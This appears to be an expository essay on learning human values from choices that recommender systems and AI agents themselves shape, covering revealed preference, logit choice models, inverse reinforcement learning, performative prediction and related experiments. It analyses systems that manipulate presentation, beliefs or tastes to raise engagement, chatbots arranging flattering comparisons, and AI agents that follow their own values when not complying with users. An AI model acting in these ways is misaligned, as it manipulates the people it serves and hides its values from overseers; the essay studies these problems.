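# Learning human values from choices in environments that the learning system itself shapes

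## What does learning values from choices assume?

Preference learning infers what people want from what they do, usually so that a computer system can act on it. A video service records which films its subscribers finish, an online shop records what its customers buy, and companies that train chatbots pay people to say which of two answers they prefer. In each case, a program uses the record to give each option a number, then favours the options with high numbers. Machine learning researchers call this way of scoring outcomes a reward function. Training pushes a system to maximise the score, which here stands for what a person wants.

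The method comes largely from economics, where researchers have inferred tastes from purchases since the 1930s. An economist who studies grocery receipts does not usually set the prices or stock the shelves. But a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next on a video, music or shopping site, largely creates the choice environment, meaning everything about a choice situation other than the chooser. On a video site, for example, it selects which films appear, in what order and with what description, then uses the choices it records to update the selection the next day. Over months, the system may also change what its users like. How well their recorded choices still show what they want depends on the assumptions used to interpret those choices, some of which date from the early economic work.

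### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses when alternatives are available. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it grew out of an attempt to free economics from talk of preferences and work with behaviour alone. Economists now use it mainly to recover preferences from behaviour and to test whether people have consistent ones. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the principle for a shopper who faces prices. If she bought one basket of goods when another cost no more, she showed that she prefers the first. What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Someone who takes the only sandwich left in the shop shows that they would rather have it than go without, but very little about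 their taste in sandwiches.

Samuelson's consistency requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, runs as follows: if the shopper once chose basket A when she could have had B, she should not on another day choose B when she could have had A. Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 to rule out longer loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Then in 1967 Afriat took up the case that researchers actually face, a finite pile of receipts. Afriat proved that a slightly relaxed version of the stronger axiom holds exactly when some utility function fits the receipts. A utility function assigns a number to every basket, and it fits if the shopper bought, each time, a basket with the highest number among those she could afford. (The theorem sets aside the empty answer that gives every basket the same number, since that would fit any receipts at all.)

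The theorem requires one set of numbers to fit every receipt. A shopper who acquires a taste for coffee in June can fail the test on her receipts for the whole year, even though she was perfectly consistent before June and after it. A bigger problem for anyone who learns from choices is that receipts can pass the test when the shop has influenced them. If a shop puts its own brand of tea at eye level every week, and a shopper picks it every week because it is there, her receipts pass. The numbers that fit them rank the shop's tea above the others, and the test can't distinguish her liking for the tea from the effect of the shelf.

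The weak axiom also assumes that an option stays the same whatever the alternatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two well-known counterexamples. A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it had there been an orange as well. A visitor happily stays for tea at a friend's house, but goes home on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people violate the axiom, and neither seems irrational. In the second case, the visitor learned something about the friend from the menu (the set of options actually offered).

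How much this matters depends on what a preference is, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. Some economists, including Gul and Pesendorfer, hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes. On a strict reading of this view, "she prefers the shop's tea" summarises a pattern in her purchases. The shelf cannot distort her preference, because its effect on what she buys is part of that pattern. Philosophers such as Hausman reply that preferences are states of mind, and that choices also reflect beliefs. A school-leaver picks a university course based partly on what they think it will lead to, so an observer who ignores those beliefs will misread the choice. The first view is adequate for predicting next week's sales, but a system designed to serve the shopper needs something closer to the second, which allows that she could have bought the wrong tea.

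### The logit choice rule

People also vary from one occasion to the next for no visible reason, and a theory that demands perfect consistency would throw out almost everyone. So a learner needs a choice model: an assumed rule that links a person's preferences to the probability of each choice. The commonest is the logit rule. Give each option $c$ a utility $u(c)$, and let $M$ be the menu. Then

$$P(c \mid M) = \frac{\exp(u(c))}{\sum_{c' \in M} \exp(u(c'))}$$

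The probability that a person picks an option is the exponential of its utility, divided by the sum of the exponentials of the utilities of all options on the menu. The person picks higher-utility options more often but sometimes picks lower-utility ones. For example, a person who values documentaries at 1 and comedies at 0 picks the documentary from a menu with one of each with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%.

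Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding 5 to every option's utility multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels, so you can never tell from a record of choices whether someone loves both films or just tolerates them. Many versions multiply utility by a number, often written $\beta$, that sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to picking the better option every time. The examples here take $\beta$ as 1, so a utility gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

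*Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) derives the rule from axioms due to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under the central axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The axiom is false in the example of the guest and the apple, but it is convenient because it lets a learner combine choices from many different menus into one scale. The Luce model was central to *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of statistical models for choices among separate options.

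Machine learning adopted the same formula under the name Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it the most common choice model in the field and doubt that it is good enough. The formula treats departures from the best option as noise, but psychologists have found that people depart from it systematically. They react to how a question is framed, anchor on the first number they hear, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Noise averages out over enough observations, but systematic errors persist, and a learner that assumes they are noise will mistake them for preferences.

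### From shopping baskets to reward functions

Ng and Russell gave the machine-learning version its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who already acts well and searches for the reward function they were maximising. The main difficulty, which Afriat's theorem had to set aside, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives every outcome zero and so makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the observed behaviour does not justify it.

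Later methods infer values using a model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that most current algorithms assume the demonstrator behaves optimally, follows the Boltzmann rule, or follows a closely related rule based on entropy. The utility of an action is then the total reward the person can expect from that action onwards. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on how people teach by demonstration, describes how an observer infers the reward function from a sequence of actions. For each candidate reward function, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the single actions to get the probability of the whole sequence, then uses Bayes' rule to see which candidates the sequence favours. The multiplication is valid only if the demonstrator's way of acting is stationary, which means that the same situation always produces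 the same probabilities. If her tastes drift halfway through, the observer treats choices made under different tastes as if they came from the same ones, and will infer a compromise between them.

When a task is hard to demonstrate, it is easier to ask people to judge attempts at it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgments to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Contractors watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of the contractors' time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. The calculation again uses the logit rule, with two clips as the menu and a clip's utility equal to the sum of its predicted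 rewards. A neural network makes these predictions and adjusts them to match the contractors' answers as closely as possible. The team also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

Unlike grocery receipts, these comparisons record choices between clips that the learning system itself produced. Three processes ran at the same time: the program acted to earn high predicted reward, contractors compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward predictor learned from the comparisons. The software also chose which pairs to show, favouring those on which several copies of the predictor disagreed. Christiano and colleagues had good reason to design it this way. When people keep judging the program's latest behaviour, they catch it exploiting mistakes in the learned reward, and their new comparisons correct those mistakes. The system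 would lose this protection if its behaviour did not affect what people compared.

Recommender systems apply the same idea less formally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in many papers on recommendation, the goal is to show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the items they find most rewarding. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when developers use reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is usually just the engagement at that step, such as a click. Services could ask people what they like instead, and some did. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, recount that Netflix once ran a public prize for predicting its customers' ratings of DVDs, but found that data on what people watched served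 its business better. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report a wider move away from ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a strange reason to prefer clicks as evidence of what people want, since clicks may predict further clicks whether or not they reflect what people want.

### Four ways for the learner to shape its evidence

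All these methods assume, though it doesn't appear in their formulas, that a person's preferences and the rule that turns them into choices already exist and stay the same whatever the learner does. Carroll and colleagues criticize the assumption about preferences in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. They point out that its standard techniques fit a single unchanging reward function to people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the system. Their criticism doesn't cover the choice rule, which can change even when preferences don't.

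It helps to write the logit rule with a separate place for each thing that could move. Let the weight of option $c$ at time $t$ be

$$w_t(c) = \mathbb{E}_{b_t}[u_t(c)] + s_t(c)$$

and let the person choose from the menu $M_t$ with probabilities proportional to $\exp(w_t(c))$. Here $u_t$ is what the person values at that time. The symbol $b_t$ stands for what they believe about the options, so the first term is the value they expect. The last term, $s_t(c)$, is any push that the option gets from the way it appears. The plain rule sets the push to zero, takes beliefs to be accurate and uses one $u$ for all times. A learner that works from total clicks ignores $M_t$ as well. An ordinary shop comes tolerably close to meeting these conditions, at least in that nobody rearranges the shelves overnight because of what one customer bought. A personalised system can rearrange all four.

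The menu is the simplest channel, because it affects the choices of even a perfectly rational person whose tastes never change. People cannot choose what they do not see. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that revealed preferences are informative only about choices that people meet in real life, which is a problem for rare but important situations such as emergencies. The limit is much tighter on a platform, where the system decides which options its users meet. The system can also reduce an option's share of choices by adding others. If a documentary has a utility of 1 and each comedy a utility of 0, as before, the logit rule gives the documentary 73% of the choices against one comedy but about 21% against ten.

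Presentation covers order, size, pictures, defaults and the wording of the offer, in so far as they influence choices without informing the person. Gorman and Armstrong simulated this effect with a video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of a video affect whether the user will enjoy it, and five others act as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has matching tastes and weaknesses, and the more closely a video fits both, the more likely the user is to watch it to the end. Across 150 simulated users, a service that knew all their tastes and weaknesses and aimed only at completed views had a completion rate of about 77%. A service that always picked the video the user would like best had a rate of about 46%. Gorman and Armstrong then scored the results by the users' preferences alone, with zero as the value of whatever else users might have done with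 the time. The first service scored about −2.4 and the second about +3. The size of that gap means little, because the modellers chose the scale and decided that tricks have no value to the viewer. But the simulation does show that the same decision can raise a system's completion rate and lower the value of what it offers.

A system influences viewers' beliefs through descriptions, trailers, reviews and summaries. A viewer whose preferences haven't changed may then pick a film because they wrongly expect it to satisfy them. They may discover the mistake ten minutes in, but the click is already in the log, where it counts in the film's favour unless somebody also records that they gave up. Gorman and Armstrong cite a related experiment in which real users clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made it harder for them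 to find it.

The fourth channel is preferences themselves, which the environment can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to think that tastes really change, and not just beliefs about how to satisfy them: models of habit and social imitation explain behaviour well, hormones and blood sugar shift what people seek, and most adults remember liking things as children that they no longer care for. Franklin and colleagues sketch a causal picture in which the context of a choice affects preferences both directly and through behaviour. For example, someone might click on an item because it was there, and come to like it after clicking on it several times. A recommender that learns from the clicks then offers more of the same, and Franklin and colleagues describe the result as a runaway feedback loop. This need not be bad for anyone, since people who acquire a taste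 for opera or chess through exposure that someone else arranged are often glad of it.

The channels are not always easy to tell apart. A film at the top of the screen may attract clicks because it is near the thumb, which is presentation, or because the viewer takes the top spot as a sign of quality, which is belief. Carroll and colleagues do not separate the last two channels. Their formal model uses a single variable, the person's cognitive state, to cover preferences, beliefs and emotions, since any of these can change how the person rates an outcome. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the model can fail to distinguish someone who has been misled from someone who has changed their mind.

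The same issues arise outside films, such as when a developer learns from people's choices between two chatbot answers, because the chatbot helped to arrange those choices. The menu is the pair of answers, so if both flatter the reader, the reader cannot choose a blunt one. Presentation includes length, headings, order and a confident tone. Beliefs matter because a reader who cannot check a calculation will rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a correct one. Preferences may also change, since a person who reads hundreds of answers in one house style may come to like that style. How strong these effects are among real users is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the logit formula.

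### One documentary, one comedy

Suppose a user has fixed tastes and values a documentary at 1 and a comedy at 0. When offered one of each on equal terms, they pick the documentary 73% of the time. If the system offers both in 20 of 100 sessions and just a comedy in the other 80, the user watches about 15 documentaries (73% of 20) and about 85 comedies.

A learner that fits the logit rule to those totals, as if both options had been on offer every time, will conclude that the user values comedy above documentary by about one and three-quarters, when the user actually prefers documentary. If it responds by offering documentaries in only 5 of the next 100 sessions, the tally becomes roughly 4 documentaries to 96 comedies, and the mistaken conclusion looks better supported although the user has not changed. In this case, anyone who kept a record of the menus can easily correct the error. Where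 comedy was the only option, its probability was 1 whatever the user's tastes, so those 80 sessions carry no information about them. The other 20 split about 15 to 5 in favor of documentary, which matches the user's actual preference.

In the next case, both films appear in every session, and the user picks the documentary only 38% of the time. Three explanations fit these choices equally well, and keeping the menus does not show which one is correct.

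| What happened | Weight of documentary | Weight of comedy | Documentary's share | Average value of what the user watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offer, original tastes | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Better placement adds 1.5 to comedy | 1 | 1.5 | 38% | 0.38 |
| A misleading description takes 1.5 off the documentary's expected value | −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 0.38 |
| The user's taste for comedy has risen by 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% | 1.31 by the new tastes, 0.38 by the old |

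The shares agree because, under the logit rule, they depend only on the gap between the two weights. Each change moves that gap by the same amount, from 1 in the documentary's favour to 0.5 in the comedy's, so the documentary's share is $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 38%. A mixture of half a point of placement, half a point of bad description and half a point of new taste would give the same figure. More sessions would estimate the 38% more precisely but would not show its cause. To tell the explanations apart, a learner needs another kind of evidence, such as choices that people make when the films swap places.

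The last column averages the value of the two films over the user's actual choices and treats the random part of those choices as noise. If placement is the cause, the user is worse off than under an equal offer, and the remedy is to move the comedy back. If the description is the cause, the user is worse off by the same amount, but the remedy is to correct the description, because moving the films would only hide the problem. A system trained on clicks shows more comedy whatever the cause. If it goes as far as showing comedy in every session, the user gets a value of 0 per session under either of these two explanations, when documentaries would have given them 1.

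Under the third explanation, more comedy may be what the user wants. By their present tastes, a comedy is worth 1.5 and a documentary 1, so the average session is worth 1.31 with the new mix and would be worth about 1.13 with the old mix of 73% documentaries. By their original tastes, the value of the average session has fallen from 0.73 to 0.38. Deciding which comparison counts requires a welfare criterion, a rule for when one outcome is better for a person than another. Even a learner that knew for certain that the user's tastes had changed would have to get that rule from something other than the clicks.

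## When can preferences be recovered from choices the system arranged?

Suppose for now that the viewer's tastes never change, and that a documentary is worth 1 to them and a comedy 0. The system can still affect the menu, the presentation and the viewer's beliefs, so the learner must correct for these effects to recover those two numbers. Good records are enough to correct for some of them, and experiments can correct for others, but some of the correction requires assumptions about the viewer that no record of choices can confirm.

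### Correcting for what people saw

If the menu is the problem, the learner can condition on it by comparing two films only in sessions that offered both. This was enough for the viewer who saw comedy alone in 80 of 100 sessions. Correcting only for how often each film was shown is not enough. Dividing the number of times the viewer chose each film by the number of times the system showed it would rank the comedy first, even though the viewer usually chose the documentary when both were offered. The documentary scores 73%, from about 15 choices in 20 showings, while the comedy scores 85%, from about 85 choices in 100 showings, because it had no competition in 80 of them.

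Conditioning on the menu can still misstate average preferences when the system shows different menus to different people. Suppose half of the viewers value documentaries at 1, the other half value them at −1, and everyone values comedies at 0. If everyone were offered both films, the first half would pick the documentary 73% of the time and the second half 27%, for an average of 50%. But the system can partly predict who likes what, so it offers both films in 80% of the first group's sessions and 20% of the second group's. The documentary then gets 64% of the choices in sessions with both films, because most of those sessions belong to people who like documentaries.

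Reweighting fixes this by counting each session in inverse proportion to the probability that the system would offer that menu to that viewer. A session from the first group then counts 1.25 times and a session from the second group 5 times, and the documentary's share comes out at 50%. The system has to log those probabilities, or somebody has to estimate them, and none of them can be zero. If the system never offers documentaries to some kind of viewer, reweighting cannot recover how often those viewers would choose them.

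Neither method helps in the harder case, where both films appear in every session and the documentary gets 38%. The learner can instead randomise which film gets the better slot. If that slot adds 1.5 to whichever film occupies it, the documentary gets 38% when the comedy has the slot and 92% when the documentary has it. Under the logit rule, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two films' shares) are −0.5 and 2.5. Their average is 1, which is the viewer's actual preference. Averaging the documentary's two shares directly gives 65%, but it would get 73% if the films were presented equally, so the learner needs the choice model as well as the experiment.

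If the share stays at 38% after the swap, placement is not the cause, but either a misleading description or a new taste could be. A second experiment can show which, by giving a random half of the viewers an accurate description. The share in that half returns to 73% if the description caused the drop and stays at 38% if the viewers now prefer comedy.

Swapping two items still cannot show whether viewers choose the top one because it is convenient or because they take its position as a sign of quality, since whichever item is on top gets both advantages. The experiment also measures only current tastes. To find out whether viewers already liked comedy or came to like it through months of comedies, the learner would have to compare viewers whom the system treated differently during those months.

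### When a model learns from its own effects

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when the model itself causes the shift. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that it generates gives back the same model. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and $\ell$ for the prediction error on one data point $Z$. A stable model $\theta_{PS}$ then satisfies

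$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to a video site. Suppose that without promotion, viewers finish 60% of the documentaries they start and 40% of the comedies. The site promotes films according to their predicted completion rates. Each point of predicted completion above 50% adds 0.3 points to actual completion, and each point below subtracts 0.3. A model trained on the original data predicts 60% for documentaries, but once the site uses it, viewers finish 63%. The retrained model predicts 63%, viewers finish 63.9%, and with further retraining both figures settle at about 64.3%. The predictions are then correct on average, so prediction error can't reveal that more than four of those points come from the site's promotion.

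Stability is also different from accuracy. In this example, the model with the lowest squared error after deployment predicts that viewers will finish 75% of documentaries, although they then finish only 67.5%. Its error is lowest because its promotion makes viewers more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the biased forecasts increase it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is smooth and curved enough, but it may never converge otherwise.

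Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about what retraining recovers. In one of Hardt's examples, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the platform predicts $f(x)$ minutes for video $x$, visitors watch it on average for

$$s(x) + \beta(x) f(x)$$

minutes. Here $s(x)$ is the stable signal, the part that does not depend on the model, and $\beta(x)$ is the strength of the feedback. When $\beta(x)$ lies between −1 and 1, retraining settles at $s(x)/(1-\beta(x))$. If the feedback is equally strong for all videos, this multiplies every signal by the same factor and the ranking survives. Hardt also shows that, in this model, the platform can change how often each video appears without changing the fit, as long as every video appears sometimes.

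Uneven feedback can reverse the ranking. Suppose visitors would watch a documentary for 20 minutes and a comedy for 15 without any promotion, and each minute the model predicts adds 0.2 minutes of viewing for the documentary and 0.5 for the comedy. With retraining, the predictions settle at 25 minutes for the documentary and 30 for the comedy. These predictions match the viewing times exactly, but those times include the extra viewing that the predictions caused.

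The record of retraining contains enough information to undo this. Starting from 15, the predictions for the comedy go to 22.5 and then 26.25. The second step is half the size of the first, so the feedback is 0.5, and subtracting half of 15 from 22.5 recovers the original 15. Hardt proves that two retraining steps are always enough in this model, but only if the signal and the feedback stay the same from one round to the next. If the visitors' tastes are also changing, the ratio of the steps reflects both that change and the feedback. Hardt suggests that the stable signal might represent the quality of a video. But if cliffhangers keep people watching whatever the platform predicts, the stable signal includes their effect too.

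### Separating preferences from mistakes

To leave out the cliffhangers, a learner would need to know that cliffhangers make people watch things they don't value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never establish this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns a reward function into a policy (a choice for every situation). The observer sees the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

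Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, including what the person would do with the films swapped, with the descriptions corrected or after any amount of persuasion. Further experiments would therefore add nothing. Every reward function $R$ still fits, because $R$ can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces $\pi$, and together they explain everything the person does.

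A viewer who always picks comedy might value nothing and pick comedies by reflex. They might also be perfectly rational and value exactly the choices they make, or hate comedies and be perfectly good at choosing what they like least. All three explanations predict the same choices, but a system meant to help this viewer would act in opposite ways under the second and third. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

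Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do with other data, may not single out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three odd explanations contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to specify the size of each bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this difference in length as a conjecture, and all such comparisons depend somewhat on the programming language. Their argument about signs is stronger. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's use of it in the realistic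 account produces a pair that predicts the same behaviour, is hardly any longer, and attributes the opposite values to the person.

People do judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that were not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The experiment with swapped films relied on the normative assumption that viewers do not value a film for being in the top slot. Most people would accept this, though no number of swaps could prove it. Similarly, if someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their behaviour fits both the theory that they want it and the theory that the advertisement overrode what they want.

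*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows what a learner can infer under stronger assumptions. Its program infers preferences from three trips that a simulated person makes through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The walker goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that treats mistakes as noise infers a preference for donuts. The paper's model instead allows for hyperbolic discounting, an inconsistency in which people give too much weight to rewards that are close at hand. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. They could also set out for the café, pass the donut shop and give in. When the program allowed for this, it put the probability that the walker prefers the café at 0.59.

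That is only a little better than even odds, from three trips. But Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain a similar route, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and the explanation they rated highest was that the walker had given in to temptation. So people share the program's assumption. It is still a judgment to infer what the walker wants from the plan she made at a distance rather than from her choice at the shop door.

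### Choices that no presentation reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without any theory of mistakes. They treat choices as a guide to welfare, whatever produced them, and describe each choice situation by the options available and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the order of the options or the default, that may affect what the person chooses but that an outsider judging the person's welfare should ignore. To decide whether a feature belongs to the option or to the situation, Bernheim and Rangel ask whether it would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its color belongs to the option, but the time at which the person decides does not carry over in the same way, so it counts as ancillary.

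Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, under any admissible ancillary condition. The resulting ranking has no cycles. They also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling some choice.

The criterion needs adapting for viewers who choose partly at random, because the logit rule gives every option some chance of being picked and the criterion would then rank nothing. Suppose a film counts as the viewer's choice in a situation if they pick it more than half the time. The viewer picks the documentary 73% of the time on equal terms, but picks the comedy 62% of the time when the comedy has the better slot. Bernheim and Rangel call this a choice reversal, and if both situations are admissible, the criterion no longer ranks the two films.

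A system can therefore remove a ranking by finding a single presentation that reverses it. If the largest push it can give a film is 1.5, it can reverse every pair whose values differ by less than that, so fewer rankings survive as it gets better at persuasion. The criterion then can't detect any harm to this viewer from a site that shows them only comedies, because the site can manipulate their choices. The randomised swap recovered a clear preference for the documentary from the same data, but this relies on the assumption that the slot adds the same push to either film, which Bernheim and Rangel do not make.

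Bernheim and Rangel's answer to this is pruning, which means excluding some situations, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". Pruning can only add rankings, because a choice that never happens in a set of situations never happens in any subset of it. Whoever decides what to prune therefore has a lot of influence over which rankings result. Bernheim and Rangel are clear that choices alone cannot determine what to prune. Someone who plans on Sunday to watch a documentary on Monday, and then watches a comedy, has made two conflicting choices. One observer will discount Monday's choice as a lapse of self-control, and another will discount Sunday's because the viewer was too far from the experience to judge it.

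The site, the user or a regulator could decide which presentations to exclude, but each has a weakness. The site knows most about how its presentations work, but it could improve its record by excluding those under which people choose what it would rather not show. The user could decide, perhaps by picking the layout in which their choices should count. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing between choice situations just creates another choice situation, and the site would have to present that one too. A regulator can check facts, so it could exclude false descriptions without much controversy. Placement is harder, because some film has to come first and no order is obviously neutral. Excluding one order would restore a ranking, but somebody would need a reason to exclude that order rather than the other.

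### Options that people did not notice

People can overlook some of the options they are offered. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) starts from evidence in marketing and psychology that shoppers consider only some of the brands on sale. A viewer who picks a comedy from a page of forty films may have noticed only six, yet by the standard argument the choice shows that they prefer it to the other thirty-nine.

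Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that people have stable preferences and pick the best option they notice. They also assume that removing an option a person did not notice does not change what that person notices. Under these assumptions, an observer can recover some preferences from choices. Suppose a viewer picks the comedy from a menu of a comedy, a documentary and a drama, but switches to the drama when the documentary is removed. The viewer must have noticed the documentary, because otherwise removing it would not have changed their choice. Since they noticed it and still picked the comedy, they prefer the comedy to the documentary. If they had stayed with the comedy after the documentary was removed, the observer could not tell whether they had rejected the documentary or never noticed it.

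The inferred preferences can contradict what the choices seem to show. A viewer who usually picks the comedy when all three films are available, and never picks the documentary, may still like the documentary best. Masatlioglu and colleagues warn that welfare judgments can mislead if they don't specify the process behind the choice.

The condition on attention is more likely to hold for a shop shelf than for a website. When a shop runs out of one brand, the others stay where they are, but a website moves the remaining items up to fill the gap. If the viewer then switches to the drama, it may be because the drama has moved to a better position, and the inference about the documentary fails. An experimenter could avoid this by leaving the removed item's space blank.

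### When an AI agent makes the choice

People now also let AI agents make the final choice for them, such as which flight to book. An observer then sees the agent's choices and has to work out whose preferences they reflect. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the agent as a mixture of two logit choosers. With probability $\alpha$, which the paper calls compliance, it follows its user's values $u$. Otherwise it follows its own values $v$. The chance that it picks option $c$ from menu $M$ is

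$$P(c \mid M) = \alpha\, P_u(c \mid M) + (1-\alpha)\, P_v(c \mid M)$$

Here $P_u(c \mid M)$ is $u(c)$ divided by the total of $u$ over the menu, and $P_v(c \mid M)$ is the same fraction for $v$. The values are positive numbers that replace the exponentials in the logit rule. The formula is called the Luce Alignment Model, after the psychologist behind that rule. Alignment is how similar $u$ and $v$ are, and it is separate from compliance. An agent whose values are very different from its user's may still do what the user would have done, as long as it complies.

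In Suleymanov's worked example, a user picks among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The agent picks each a third of the time, as if it were indifferent. When only the first two options are on offer, the agent picks them with probabilities 7/15 and 8/15, so the odds between them change from 1:1 to 7:8. A single logit chooser would have kept the odds at 1:1. From the size of the change, Suleymanov's formula gives a compliance of one half. The agent's own values are in the ratio 1:2:3, the reverse of the user's ranking.

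The method has two limits. If the agent's choices are identical to the user's, nobody can tell whether it shares the user's values or merely complies. A small drop in compliance would be harmless if it shares them, but could do harm if it merely complies. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can almost always recover the two sets of values when there are four or more options, but cannot tell which set belongs to the user.

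Arranged choices are also a problem for this method. If the user's own choices came from a site that gave one option the best slot, the estimate of $u$ includes the slot's effect, and the method counts an agent that reproduces that estimate as perfectly faithful.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an agent that may misread the menu of options. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, and the agent returns one from a political science journal because it defines economics more broadly than the user does. At first, they assume only that if one menu contains another, the agent's reading of the first contains its reading of the second. Then if the agent picks $y$ from a small menu and $x$ from a larger one that includes the small one, it considered $y$ both times and ranks $x$ higher. Its choices don't determine how it ranks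 other pairs, so its recommendations can all suit its user even if its preferences differ from the user's.

Kops and Tsakas need a stronger condition, double monotonicity, to recover the agent's whole ranking. Under this condition, the agent's reading of one menu contains its reading of another exactly when the first menu contains the second. Such an agent swaps the names of the options consistently, so an observer can work out its preferences completely even though the agent may recommend things that are not on the menu. Knowing only that the agent always picks something from the menu reveals nothing about its preferences, since the agent could be overlooking any of the other options.

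Both of these papers are theoretical. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) instead reports an experiment testing whether people communicate their preferences to an AI agent better through choices or through instructions. Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States online and analysed the results of 267. Each subject chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences, with their choices still in view. They then faced 13 new but similar pairs. One AI agent received the subject's first 13 choices and another received the prompt, and both predicted the new choices. The agents' decisions could determine the subject's bonus, which gave subjects a reason to take both tasks seriously.

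| What the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and Ellis and Huang got similar main results with GPT-5.4. Choices beat prompts by three percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Two well-selected choices were enough to match a prompt, but two easy ones were not. A prompt written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so text can carry the information, and the problem seems to be how people describe their preferences. Results varied a lot between subjects. Choices worked better for 46% and prompts for 28%, with ties for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions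 to the better agent, which is not significantly different from guessing.

Ellis and Huang selected every lottery, showed the same five summary statistics for each, and gave the agents no influence over what subjects saw. They also did not tell subjects that the second set of choices would serve as the test, so that nobody would try to match their own prompt. The 74% therefore measures how well a model can learn from choices it did not arrange. The rate could easily be higher on a platform that arranges both the choices it learns from and the choices it predicts, because the system can steer people towards what it predicted.

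## How much do real systems change what people choose and want?

A system that steers people towards its own predictions looks more accurate than it is. How much this matters depends on how well the steering works, which researchers test by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system and comparing the groups afterwards. Most of these experiments measure what people choose, say they like or believe, usually within minutes. Only a few measure whether any effect lasts for months.

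### The order of products in a shop

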